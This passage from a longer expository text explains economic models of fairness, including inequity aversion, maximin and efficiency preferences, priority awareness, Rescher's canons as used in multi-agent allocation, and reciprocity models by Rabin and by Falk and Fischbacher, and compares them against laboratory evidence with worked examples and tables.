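u<sub>i</sub> = f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, σ<sub>i</sub>), where σ<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub>/Σx<sub>j</sub>

Here the sum includes the agent's own payoff, so σ is the agent's share of the total. For a given payoff, utility is highest when the share is 1/n and falls as the share moves away from that. If nobody gets anything, the model sets σ at 1/n. The model does not specify the exact form of f. The woman with 30 euros, between people with 50 and 10, has exactly a third of the money, so in this model the division does not lower her utility. With the Fehr and Schmidt function, the same division lowered her utility by 9.

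Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, published a different kind of model in 2002. Their agents care about the worst-off person and about the total, and do not mind gaps as such:

u<sub>i</sub> = (1 − λ)x<sub>i</sub> + λ[δ × min(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) + (1 − δ) × Σx<sub>j</sub>]

Lambda, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on the good of the group rather than on her own payoff. Delta divides that weight between the lowest payoff in the group and the sum of all payoffs. Economists call the wish to raise the lowest payoff a maximin preference. In these experiments, they use "efficiency" to mean a larger total.

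With two players, Charness and Rabin's model differs from Fehr and Schmidt's in the sign of the weight an agent puts on the other person's payoff when she is behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, an agent who is behind has a utility of (1 + α)x<sub>i</sub> − αx<sub>j</sub>, which falls as the other person's payoff rises. When she is ahead, her utility is (1 − β)x<sub>i</sub> + βx<sub>j</sub>, which rises with the other person's payoff. In Charness and Rabin's model, the other person's payoff never lowers her utility, but it counts for less when the other person is richer.

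An agent that follows Charness and Rabin's formula never pays to make someone poorer, so it accepts every positive offer in the Ultimatum Game. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that the formula can't explain rejections. They attribute rejections to reciprocity and add a separate term that lowers the weight on the payoff of anyone who has behaved badly.

### A division on which all three disagree

In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel had economics and business students in Berlin choose between ways of paying three people. In one treatment, the person choosing received 8 marks whatever she did, so selfishness couldn't affect the result. The utilities in this table again assume an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3.

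| | Person 1 | Chooser | Person 3 | Fehr and Schmidt utility | Chooser's share | Total | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 5 | 5.15 | 27.6% | 29 | 21 of 30 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 3 | 5.75 | 33.3% | 24 | 8 of 30 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 6.35 | 42.1% | 19 | 1 of 30 |

Charness and Rabin's model selects A, which has both the highest minimum and the highest total. Ockenfels and Bolton's selects B, where the chooser has exactly a third. Fehr and Schmidt's selects C. Each step down the table takes 3 marks from the richer person and 2 from the poorer one, so the chooser is 3 less behind and only 2 further ahead. This raises the chooser's utility in Fehr and Schmidt's model if her alpha is at least as large as her beta, even though two people receive less and nobody receives more.

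Only one student chose C, which counts against the standard form of inequity aversion but not every form. Engelmann and Strobel note that a beta larger than alpha could explain choosing A, and that a loss of utility that rises with the square of the gap could explain choosing B. They also warn against reading the nine choices of B and C as proof of inequity aversion, since people make mistakes when choosing among three options.

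The pattern barely changed when the chooser's own payoff depended on her choice. In another version she received 7 marks in A, 8 in B and 9 in C, so C was the best option both for a selfish chooser and under the Fehr and Schmidt function. Of 30 students, 23 still chose A and only 3 chose C.

### Experiments that separate the models

Ockenfels and Bolton's model, which compares a player's payoff with the average, has done worst in these tests. Charness and Rabin let 24 people choose between 575 for everyone and a division that gave the chooser 600 and the other two players 900 and 300. The chooser gets a third of the total either way, so the model predicts that she will take the extra 25, but 54% chose the equal division. Both other models can explain this choice, one by the gaps between the chooser's payoff and the others', and the other by the low payoff of the player who would get 300.

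Engelmann and Strobel found the same in their taxation games, where a person in the middle could move money between a richer and a poorer person. Across the two main versions, 60% of 136 students chose the division that Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts, and 23% chose the one that fits Ockenfels and Bolton's. But the division predicted by Fehr and Schmidt's function also gave the most to the poorest person. When Engelmann and Strobel included a maximin preference in a statistical analysis of all their treatments, the Fehr and Schmidt terms explained nothing further.

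They separated the two explanations by making the chooser the richest of the three. She always received 12 and could give the others 11 and 2, 8 and 3, or 5 and 4. The gaps between her payoff and theirs add up to 11, 13 and 15, so an inequity-averse chooser should take the first division. However, 27% chose the first and 53% chose the last, which gives the most to the poorest person and makes the payoffs of the two non-choosers nearly equal. A self-centred function does not account for equality between the non-choosers.

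In another treatment, the chooser was always the poorest. She received 4 whichever division she chose, and the others received 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. Because the lowest payoff is always 4, a maximin preference doesn't favor any of the divisions. The first has the largest total, and the last has the smallest gaps between payoffs. Of Engelmann and Strobel's 30 students, 60% chose the division with the largest total.

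In their reply, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, argued that the result depended on who took part. They repeated this treatment with students of economics and business and with other people:

| Participants | Largest total (14, 4, 5) | Smallest gaps (8, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and business students, Berlin (30, the original result) | 60% | 33% |
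| Economics and business students, Munich (109) | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich (83) | 25% | 54% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich (58) | 53% | 31% |
| Law and medical students and bank staff, Zurich (162) | 33% | 52% |

The difference between the groups is large and appears in both cities. Political views didn't predict the choices, but women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose the smallest gaps. Fehr and colleagues suggest that economists either choose the subject because they value efficiency or learn to value it in their first semester. The first explanation seems more likely for the Berlin students, because Engelmann and Strobel tested them in the opening weeks of an introductory course.

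Fehr and colleagues also criticised the statistical analysis. The variables for the total, the chooser's own payoff and the two kinds of gap are linearly dependent. Any one can be calculated from the others, so the analyst has to leave one out. Engelmann and Strobel left out the chooser's own payoff and found no effect of the gaps. If they had left out the variable for being ahead instead, the total would have been statistically insignificant. This weakens the claim that gaps explain nothing, but it does not affect the choices in the individual treatments.

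The treatment with the poorest chooser, which they call a clean test of inequity aversion against efficiency, rules out concern for the worst-off member of the group as a motive. But a chooser may ignore her own payoff, since it is fixed, and want to help the poorer of the other two, in which case she too would choose 8 and 7. So would someone who wants to be less far behind the others on average, whether out of fairness or rivalry. The 54% in Munich therefore shows that many people outside economics will accept a smaller total for the sake of something else, but not that their reason is the one in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

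Charness and Rabin's wider set of experiments, with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, points away from inequity aversion. When one player could choose between 400 each and a division that gave her 400 and the other player 750, 69% chose the second. Fehr and Charness point out that a selfish person might do the same, since it cost her nothing. In a stricter version, the second option gave her only 375. About half of the participants still chose it, giving up 25 so that the other player would get 750 instead of 400. No positive alpha (the weight on having less than the other player) can explain that choice. Across the seven two-person games in which only one player decided, 97% of choices were consistent with Charness and Rabin's model and 75% with inequity aversion. Flexible models do well on this measure because they rule out few choices. Where a model allowed only one answer, Charness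 and Rabin's was right for 54 of 62 choices and inequity aversion for 49 of 106.

These participants were also mostly students. Fehr and Charness compare studies that classified people with a series of choices between an equal division and various unequal ones. Inequality-averse people made up 7% to 12% of the student samples, but 23% to 68% of the broader ones. Selfish people were much more common among students. A designer who relied only on the student experiments would probably underestimate how much the public minds inequality.

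People's choices also depend on the setting. When Fehr and colleagues had economics students play an Ultimatum Game first, the share who chose the largest total fell by 15 percentage points in the treatment where the chooser was poorest, perhaps because the students had begun to see the others as opponents. Fehr and Charness also report that people dislike being behind more in strategic games than in simple divisions. The Fehr and Schmidt function is therefore the safer starting point for a program that bargains with people, since it can at least predict refusals. A formula that includes the lowest payoff and the total fits the evidence better for a program that divides money among others and has no stake of its own.

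### What a list of payoffs leaves out

All three formulas compute a number from the payoffs alone, so two situations with the same payoffs get the same number, however the payoffs came about. Charness and Rabin tested whether people's choices also depend only on payoffs by giving them the same choice after different events. Player B could take 400 for each player, or accept 375 so that player A got 750. In some games A had no move, and in others A had first passed up a guaranteed outcome to let B decide.

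| What A had passed up | B gave up 25 to help A |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because A had no move | 49% of 80 |
| 725 to 800 for A and nothing for B | 38% of 120 |
| 550 for each | 11% of 66 |

In the last row, A had turned down a good equal outcome in the hope of getting 750 at B's expense, and most people refused to allow it. A formula that uses only the payoffs has to predict the same rate in every row. A more accurate formula would also have to include what A could have done instead.

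A model would also need to represent who was responsible for an outcome. In two three-person games, player A could have secured 800 for everyone but instead left the decision to player C, who got 400 either way. C decided which of the other two received 1,200 and which received very little. In 30 of 36 cases, C gave the small amount to A. In one of the games, this left A with 100, whereas the alternative would have left B with 200. Giving A the small amount therefore meant a lower minimum, a lower total and larger gaps overall, yet 12 of 15 people did so. Their choice makes sense only if they held A responsible.

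Refusals in the Ultimatum Game may have the same source. Under the Fehr and Schmidt function, a responder who turns down 200 out of 1,000 must have an alpha above one third. She should then also prefer both players getting nothing to an 800/200 split that nobody proposed. Charness and Rabin offered 36 people that choice, and none destroyed the money. When another player had passed up an equal split to create the choice, 6 of 58 did. That rate is low compared with refusals in the Ultimatum Game, so Charness and Rabin treat the comparison as limited evidence. Still, if a dislike of unequal payoffs were enough to cause refusals, some of the 36 should have destroyed the money.

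The formulas also do not account for why a gap exists. Fehr and Schmidt take equal payoffs as the fair reference point because participants enter the laboratory as equals, know nothing about each other and receive their roles at random. They say that the right reference point in other settings is an empirical question. If one of two colleagues has worked twice as many hours, people may resent equal pay, yet the function would score it as perfectly fair.

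Even in the laboratory, people sometimes compare an offer with what others in their position get, rather than with the proposer's payoff. In *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) told responders the average offer before they decided whether to accept their own. Both offers and rejections rose. The information didn't change the gap between a responder's payoff and her proposer's, but she now knew what responders usually got. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that responders were reacting to departures from a norm of equity, and that a dislike of income gaps doesn't fit the results.

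Fehr and Schmidt knowingly left intentions out, because including them would have required a much more difficult branch of game theory and they wanted to analyse markets and large groups. They suggest that their function can capture intentions indirectly. Engelmann and Strobel think this may work only because, in the games researchers usually study, a player who treats someone unfairly also ends up richer. An agent that recklessly damages a shared resource may end up poorer than its victims. Under the Fehr and Schmidt function, a payment to that agent would then be a step towards fairness.

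## Adjusting for priority, merit and need

Suppose two colleagues earn 300 euros for a job on which one worked 20 hours and the other 10. The inequity-aversion function would treat 150 euros each as perfectly fair, but many people would prefer 200 and 100. In Adams's equity theory, a division between A and B is fair when

payoff of A / input of A = payoff of B / input of B

Paying the two colleagues 200 and 100 euros gives each of them 10 euros an hour, whereas an even split gives one 7.50 an hour and the other 15.

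The formula doesn't specify what counts as an input. It could be hours, results, or the price someone paid, and the same ratio works for need if need replaces the input. *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013) quotes Aristotle's principle that unequal treatment should be in proportion to the relevant differences between people. Much disagreement about fairness is over which differences are relevant.

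### Three fairness ideals

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues measured this disagreement in 2007 among 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student received 300 kroner, about 50 dollars, and chose how much to invest in each of two games, up to 200 kroner per game. A random draw decided whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. Each student then saw what a partner had invested and produced, and proposed how to divide their joint income.

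Cappelen and colleagues considered three ideals. A strict egalitarian divides the income equally in every case. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible only for their choices, and so divides it in proportion to investment. The economist James Konow had earlier called this the accountability principle. A libertarian gives each player what he or she produced. The ideals lead to these divisions:

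| Player 1 | Player 2 | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 doubles to 400 | 100 doubles to 200 | 300 and 300 | 400 and 200 | 400 and 200 |
| 200 quadruples to 800 | 200 doubles to 400 | 600 and 600 | 600 and 600 | 800 and 400 |
| 200 doubles to 400 | 100 quadruples to 400 | 400 and 400 | 533 and 267 | 400 and 400 |
| 200 quadruples to 800 | 100 doubles to 200 | 500 and 500 | 667 and 333 | 800 and 200 |

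The students' proposals did not reveal their ideals directly, because most students also wanted money. The average offer was 27.1% of the income, 31% of offers left the partner with nothing, and 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required. The average offer also cannot show which ideals people hold, because under every ideal the two players' fair offers add up to the total and therefore average half of it.

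Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimated the ideals together with the weight people put on fairness. If m is the income a person considers fair for herself, X the total, and y the amount she keeps, her utility is

V = g × y − b × (y − m)²/(2X)

Here g is the weight on money and b the weight on fairness. She does best by keeping m + (g/b)X, which is more than she thinks fair, though the excess shrinks as b grows. Someone in the middle of the estimated distribution who thinks an even split of 1,000 kroner is fair would offer 350. Because the loss rises with the square of the deviation, this function can produce offers between nothing and half, which the Fehr and Schmidt function rarely does.

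The estimated shares were 43.5% strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians, though the data were not good enough to classify individual students. Even in this small and homogeneous sample, any single standard would have conflicted with the ideal of more than half the students. The mix also varies between countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) found that the meritocratic view, which accepts inequality due to merit but not luck, is most common in the West, while the libertarian and egalitarian views have substantial support in many countries.

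### The priority awareness model

*Priority Awareness* (De Jong, Tuyls and colleagues, 2008) proposes that attention to priorities is a third motive for human fairness, besides inequity aversion and reciprocity. A priority is a number that represents an agent's special claim to a resource. For example, priority mail costs more, so everyone agrees that it should arrive sooner.

The model changes the payoffs before the agent compares them. Agent i has a priority p<sub>i</sub> and a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, which measures how much the priority matters to it. Its perceived payoff is

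x̂<sub>i</sub> = (w<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub>) × x<sub>i</sub> + (1 − w<sub>i</sub>) × x<sub>i</sub>

The perceived payoffs replace the real ones in the inequity-aversion function. With a weight of 0, priority has no effect. With a weight of 1, the model divides each payoff by the agent's priority, so two agents perceive equality when their payoffs are in proportion to their priorities. This is Adams's condition with priority as the input. If the two colleagues have priorities of 2 and 1, payoffs of 200 and 100 euros are both perceived as 100.

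This version of the model can represent all three Norwegian ideals. Equal priorities give the strict egalitarian division, investments used as priorities give the liberal egalitarian one, and incomes used as priorities give the libertarian one. The designer still has to choose between them by setting the priorities.

De Jong and colleagues also give each agent a range of tolerated weights, from w<sub>min</sub> to w<sub>max</sub>. A division is acceptable if every agent can find a weight in its range that gives it a positive utility. Suppose a responder has a priority of 2, an alpha of 0.6 and a range from 0.5 to 1, and a proposer with a priority of 1 offers her 40 of 100 euros. With a weight of 1, she perceives her share as 20 euros and the proposer's as 60, so her utility is 20 − 24 = −4. With a weight of 0.5, she perceives her share as 30 euros and the proposer's as 60, so her utility is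 30 − 18 = 12 and she accepts.

The range is meant to reflect that people's limits are gradual. Someone who wants 50% will probably also take 49.5%, and is a little less likely to take 49%. The rule does not reproduce this. Because one suitable weight is enough, the responder in the example effectively always uses 0.5, which lowers her threshold from 42.9 euros to 33.3 but leaves it just as sharp.

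### Placing a robot between two shelves

The model grew out of a project on gathering goods in storage facilities. De Jong and colleagues asked 50 faculty members and students to place a robot on a line between two pickup points, A and B, so that all customers of a shop would be satisfied. Each customer had a 60% chance of wanting the item at A and a 40% chance of wanting the one at B. Placing the robot at A minimises the average waiting time, but 45 of the 50 respondents put it between A and the middle. When the probability of a request for A rose, they moved the robot closer to A, but chose A itself only when the probability was very high.

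To apply the model, de Jong and colleagues treat each group of customers as one agent whose priority is the probability of its item. The customers wait midway between A and B, which are 2 units apart. A robot at distance a from A needs a + 1 units of time to deliver the item at A and 3 − a to deliver the one at B. Because shorter waits are better, de Jong and colleagues convert each delay into a positive payoff, which amounts to subtracting it from 4. The payoff is then 3 − a for group A and a + 1 for group B.

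The fair position is the one where both groups have the same utility, which requires equal perceived payoffs whatever their alphas and betas. With both weights at 1,

(3 − a)/0.6 = (a + 1)/0.4

Multiplying out gives 1.2 − 0.4a = 0.6a + 0.6, so a = 0.6. Inequity aversion without priorities would put the robot in the middle.

| Distance from A | Wait for item A | Wait for item B | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
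| 0 (minimises the average) | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 (priority awareness) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| 1 (inequity aversion) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Most respondents placed the robot between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.6 was the most common choice. Weights from about 0.32 to 1 cover that range. With a weight of 1, the model moves the robot to A once the probability reaches 75%, which is at least compatible with the respondents' choices.

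However, a rule without any priorities makes the same prediction. Suppose a planner treats all customers alike but thinks each extra minute of waiting is worse than the one before, and therefore minimises the average of the squared waiting times. The best position for a 60% probability is still 0.6, and the two rules agree at every other probability. The survey is good evidence that people reject the shortest average wait as a standard of fairness, but it can't show whether they were giving priority to the larger group or trying to spare the smaller one a long wait.

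### Dividing money with richer and poorer people

The larger survey was an Ultimatum Game with imaginary money. De Jong and colleagues received 160 usable questionnaires from students and staff of three faculties at Maastricht. Respondents stated what they would offer and the least they would accept when dividing 10, 1,000 or 100,000 euros. They did this first for a standard game, in which 92% had assumed that the other player was as wealthy as they were, and then for games with someone ten times richer or ten times poorer. A poorer responder could have prompted lower offers, since he might be glad of anything. The average offers went the other way:

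| Responder's wealth | Average offer out of 10 euros | Average offer out of 100,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times richer than the proposer | about 30% | about 15% |
| Equal | 45% | about 25% |
| Ten times poorer than the proposer | about 65% | about 45% |

De Jong and colleagues report a median offer of 50% for all three levels of wealth, but this can't be right for the largest sum. If at least half of the respondents had offered 50% or more, the average could not have been below 25%. Perhaps they mean the most common offer.

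The effect of wealth is large, and many respondents offered a poorer person more than half, which the Fehr and Schmidt function cannot explain. But respondents in this survey weren't giving away real money. De Jong and colleagues compared the answers for the standard game with earlier experiments and found them similar. That check doesn't cover the games with unequal wealth, and there is little to compare the answers for 100,000 euros with, because no research institute in Europe can afford to pay out such sums.

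The model explains the direction of the effect better than its size. De Jong and colleagues show that with priorities of 1 and 4 and a weight of 1, players perceive a 20 to 80 split as even. But respondents heard that the other player was ten times poorer, and the model has no rule for converting that into a priority. With priorities of 1 and 4, a responder with an alpha of 0.6 would refuse half of the money unless her weight were below about 0.83. A designer can adjust the priorities and weights until the model fits, so a good fit to these answers is weak evidence that it would predict new ones well.

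### Units, zero points and false claims

Unless the weight is 0 or 1, the verdict also depends on the units in which the designer expresses priority. If both weights in the robot example are 0.5, priorities of 0.6 and 0.4 put the robot at about 0.73. The same priorities written as 6 and 4 put it at about 0.93, and written as percentages, 60 and 40, at about 0.99. This happens because the second part of the formula, (1 − w)x, does not contain the priority. As the priority numbers get larger, the first part shrinks towards zero and the priorities stop affecting the verdict.

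An estimated weight can therefore be interpreted only if the scale of the priorities is known. Suppose someone thinks it fair to give 65 of 100 euros to a person with ten times her own claim. The weight that fits this judgement is 0.51 if the priorities are 1 and 10, but 0.10 if they are 0.1 and 1. A designer could avoid this by making the priorities add up to 1, or by dividing the payoff by p to the power w. As long as the agents share a weight, a change of units then cancels out, and a weight of 0.5 puts the robot at about 0.80 on any scale.

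The zero point of the payoffs causes a separate problem, even when the weight is 1. De Jong and colleagues in effect subtracted the delay from 4, but 4 is arbitrary. Subtracting the delay from 5 instead moves the robot from 0.6 to 0.4, and subtracting it from 7 moves the robot to A. If the designer counts each delay as a negative payoff, the robot ends up at 1.4, closer to the item that fewer people want. Dividing a loss by a high priority makes the loss count for less, so the agent with the stronger claim gets the longer wait. The model is safer for allocating money, which has a natural zero, than for allocating waiting time or chores.

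De Jong and colleagues also assume that priorities are true and that all agents know them. In an open system, agents have a reason to exaggerate their priorities. If group A, which makes 60% of requests, could claim to make 70%, the robot would move from 0.6 to 0.2. De Jong and colleagues point out that cryptography would let agents calculate their utilities without seeing each other's priorities and payoffs. This would protect privacy but make false priorities harder to notice.

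### Combining several kinds of claim

The priority awareness model needs a single number for each agent, so somebody has to decide beforehand how much weight to give need relative to effort. Jeremy Pitt and others have worked since 2012 on systems in which the agents decide this themselves. They build on the work of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who in 1966 listed seven traditional principles, or canons, of distributive justice: equality, need, productive contribution, effort, social usefulness, supply and demand, and merit. Rescher thought that each canon was inadequate alone, and that justice consists in working out which claims are legitimate in a given context and how to reconcile them when they conflict.

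Pitt and colleagues turn the canons into rankings of the agents, based mostly on conduct that others can observe. They leave out merit as irrelevant to their setting and rank equality in three ways. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Distributive Justice*, list the measures:

| Canon | Who comes first |
|---|---|
| Equality | The agent with the lowest average allocation, the fewest rounds with any allocation, or the lowest satisfaction |
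| Need | The agent with the lowest average demand |
| Contribution | The agent that has put most into the pool |
| Effort | The agent that has taken part in most rounds |
| Social usefulness | The agent that has most often done the job of allocating |
| Supply and demand | The agent that has most often taken exactly what it was given |

The measure of need ranks agents with large needs last, which is odd. It assumes that all agents need about the same in the long run, so those that have asked for the least so far will need the most later. The measure also discourages agents from overstating their needs. It would give the wrong order where needs differ permanently, as between a sick person and a healthy one. *A Comparative Analysis of Fairness and Satisfaction in Multi-Agent Resource Allocation* (2025) defines need in the same way but describes a simulation in which agents with higher needs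 rank higher.

The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method, treating each canon as a voter. With three agents, a canon gives 3 points to the agent it ranks first, 2 to the next and 1 to the last. The system multiplies each canon's points by its weight and adds them up for each agent. The agent with the most points receives everything it asked for, then the next agent does, until the resource runs out.

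In Pitt and Mertzani's example, three canons with equal weights rank three agents:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from canon 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Points from canon 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Points from canon 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total before weighting | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Agent 3 is served first. The agents then vote on the canons in their own interest, each preferring those that rank it highly. Agent 1 gives 3 points to canon 1 and splits the remaining 3 between the other two. When all have voted, the canons have 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points. Canon 1 is below the average of 6, so its weight falls, and the weight of canon 3 rises. Here the vote strengthens the canon that favours agent 3, which was already first. The equality canons counteract this over time, because an agent that has just received a large allocation drops in their rankings.

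Using ranks removes the problem with units, since agents rank the same whether contributions are recorded in litres or gallons. But ranks discard the size of the differences between agents, so an agent that contributes ten times as much as the next one gains the same single point as an agent that contributes 1% more. The order of two agents can also depend on a third. Suppose one canon ranks agent A above agent B and another ranks B above A, so that they tie. If a newcomer ranks between them under the first canon and below both under the second, A gets 5 points and B gets 4. In an open system, A's owner might add the newcomer to break the tie.

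### What the simulations found

Pitt and colleagues tested the method in a version of the Public Goods Game with permanent scarcity. Each agent needs more than it can produce, so the agents have to pool resources, but they can withhold them, exaggerate their needs or take more than their allocation. An agent that stays dissatisfied for long enough leaves. Pitt and colleagues compared the method with fixed weights and with equal rations. Only the full set of canons with weights set by vote produced a group that lasted and benefited the agents that followed the rules. Single rounds were often quite unfair, since the agents at the front of the queue got everything they asked for and others got nothing, but the accumulated result over the rounds was very fair.

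Fairness here means a low Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all values are equal. Pitt and colleagues calculated it from the share of its total demand that each agent received. The canons of effort and contribution were included so that the method would respect differences in both, but this index measures equality, so it cannot show whether the method did. People did not judge the allocations either, though Pitt and Mertzani acknowledge that fairness is also a subjective experience.

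*A Comparative Analysis* also reports that adjustable weights reduce inequality. In its simulation of 50 agents, the Gini index was 0.35 with fixed weights and 0.22 when the system adjusted them without a vote. Its other measure, a "fairness ratio", is weak evidence because it divides the average allocation by the average request, so giving everything to one agent would score the same as sharing that amount equally.

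Ospina and Sánchez (2025), in *A Computational Justice Model for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Ad Hoc Networks*, question whether the vote is necessary. They removed one of the equality measures, the number of rounds in which an agent had received anything, because it also helps agents that break the rules. They then simulated 27 honest agents and 3 that sometimes overstated their demands, in a different game whose common resource shrinks when agents behave selfishly:

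| Version | Resource left at the end | Satisfaction of honest agents | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt and colleagues, fixed weights | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pitt and colleagues, weights set by vote | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Ospina and Sánchez | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Voting improved the original version somewhat. In a separate test of their own version, however, Ospina and Sánchez found that 0.83 of the resource remained with fixed weights and only 0.70 with voting. The choice of canons seems to matter at least as much as who sets the weights. The Gini index was 0.01 in all three versions, even where honest agents were almost completely dissatisfied, so that index alone would not have distinguished them.

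When the selfish agents took more than their allocation instead of exaggerating their demands, every version failed, and at most 0.03 of the resource remained. Ranking claims has no effect on agents that ignore the ranking. Ospina and Sánchez suggest adding penalties for such agents.

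## Judging intentions, favouritism and procedure

Even when two people have equal claims, their reaction to a division depends on which other divisions were possible. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) showed this with Ultimatum Games in which the proposer chose between two offers. One was always 8/2, meaning 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other was 5/5, 2/8, 10/0 or, to leave the proposer no choice, another 8/2.

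Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, report that 44% of responders refused 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and 27% when the alternative was 2/8. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, give 9% for the game with 10/0. They found the same order when they repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students in Sydney:

| Alternative to 8/2 | Refusals in the original experiment | Refusals in Sydney |
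|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | 60% |
| 2/8 | 27% | 42% |
| 10/0 | 9% | 18% |

When the proposer had no choice, 14% of the Sydney students refused.

A model based only on payoffs predicts the same rate in every row because it doesn't use the unchosen offer. If its distribution of alphas is fitted to the 44% in the first row, it also predicts 44% in the third, almost five times the actual rate.

The proposers' choices suggest why responders might react this way. In the original experiment, 31% of proposers chose 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5, but 73% chose it when the alternative was 2/8, which would have left them with the smaller share. A proposer who chose 8/2 was therefore greedier than most if the alternative was 5/5, but not if it was 2/8.

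### Blame or disappointment

A responder who could have had 5 might also refuse 2 out of disappointment, without considering the proposer's motives. Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, separated the two explanations by telling 50 responders that a computer had picked the offer at random in some rounds. Earlier experiments had often replaced the proposer with a computer, so nobody lost anything when the responder refused. In this experiment, responders believed that refusing would cost a real person money, whether that person or the computer had picked the offer.

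When 5/5 was available, responders refused 8/2 in 52.0% of rounds if the proposer had chosen it and in 42.5% if the computer had. With the other alternatives, who chose made no significant difference. The alternative offer affected refusals in both kinds of round. On average, responders refused 47.3% of the time when the alternative was 5/5 and 18.6% when it was 10/0. Blame therefore accounts for about 10 percentage points in this study, and comparison with the alternative offer for about 29.

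Güney and Newell found a larger role for intentions. In a second experiment, with 45 participants, the proposer did not choose the offer. Refusals fell to 37% when the alternative was 5/5 and 15% when it was 10/0, so the gap between the two games shrank from 42 points to 22. Güney and Newell compared different groups of people, whereas Radke and colleagues compared the same people's decisions, so the smaller estimate from Radke and colleagues is probably safer. On either estimate, a model needs to represent both what the proposer could have offered and whether the proposer made the choice.

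### Rabin's kindness function

Rabin's 1993 model was the first to define reciprocity precisely. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, set it out step by step. The model first measures how kind the proposer is to the responder:

kindness = (what she gets − fair payoff) / (the most he could have given her − the least)

The responder's fair payoff is halfway between the most and the least the proposer could have given her, leaving out any outcome that could be improved for one player without making the other worse off. Suppose he expects her to accept any offer. If he chooses 8/2 over 5/5, the fair payoff is 3.5 and his kindness is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −0.5. If he chooses 8/2 over 10/0, the fair payoff is 1 and his kindness is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5.

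This captures the contrast between the first and last rows of the table but doesn't account for the middle row. A proposer who chooses 8/2 over 2/8 has a kindness of (2 − 5)/6, which is again −0.5. When there are only two offers, the less generous one always scores −0.5, however small the difference between them. A proposer with no choice scores 0, so the model also doesn't explain the 14% of refusals in that case.

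The responder's utility combines her payoff with both players' kindness:

u<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + f<sub>j</sub> × (1 + f<sub>i</sub>)

Here f<sub>j</sub> is the kindness she perceives in him and f<sub>i</sub> is her kindness in return. Accepting counts as 0, and refusing, which leaves him with nothing, counts as −1. If the ten coins they are dividing are worth 35 cents each, her two are worth 0.70 euros. If he passed up 5/5, accepting gives her 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and refusing gives her 0 + (−0.5) × 0 = 0, so she accepts.

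But suppose she thinks he expected her to refuse 8/2 and accept 5/5. In that case he chose to leave her with nothing when he could have given her five coins, so his kindness is −1. Accepting now gives her 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, so she refuses. She turns down the same offer only because her belief about what he expected has changed.

She therefore needs a first-order belief about what he will do and a second-order belief about what he expects her to do. In ordinary game theory, payoffs depend only on actions, so Rabin used psychological game theory, in which payoffs can also depend on beliefs.

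Fehr and Schmidt consider the model important but poorly suited to prediction. The model adds money to a kindness score that has no unit, so the currency unit affects the result. If the payoffs in the example are in cents, accepting is worth 69.5 or 69, and kindness hardly matters. When the stakes are small enough for kindness to matter, the model always has one equilibrium in which both players are kind and another in which both are hostile, each sustained by the players' expectations. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the model in 2004 to larger groups and to games with several moves, in which players revise their beliefs during play. According to Fehr and Schmidt, the analysis is very complex even for simple games, and there are usually still several equilibria.

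### Combining intentions with outcomes

Falk and Fischbacher began by asking 111 students in Zurich how kind they considered various divisions of 10 francs, on a scale from −100 to +100. The average rating of 8/2 depended on what else the other person could have offered:

| Other offers available | Average rating of 8/2 |
|---|---|
| Every other split in whole francs | −71.9 |
| 5/5 and 2/8 | −70.6 |
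| 2/8 only | −47.7 |
| None | −31.5 |
| Only less generous offers | −9.1 |

The students considered an 8/2 offer unkind even from someone who had no choice, so the outcome itself mattered to them. Rabin's formula would class the offer in the last case as kind, but the students still rated it slightly negative.

In Falk and Fischbacher's model, kindness is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor ϑ. For an offer that leaves the responder behind, ϑ is 1 if the proposer could have given her more. Otherwise it is ε, a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. Someone with an ε of 1 cares only about outcomes, as in the inequity-aversion models, and someone with an ε of 0 cares only about intentions. The responder's utility is

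u<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + ρ × ϑ × (π<sub>i</sub> − π<sub>j</sub>) × σ

Here π<sub>i</sub> and π<sub>j</sub> are the payoffs she thinks the proposer expects for her and for himself. σ is how much her reply raises or lowers his payoff from what he expected, and ρ is how strongly she wants to reciprocate. If she moves more than once, the model sums the second part of the formula over all her moves.

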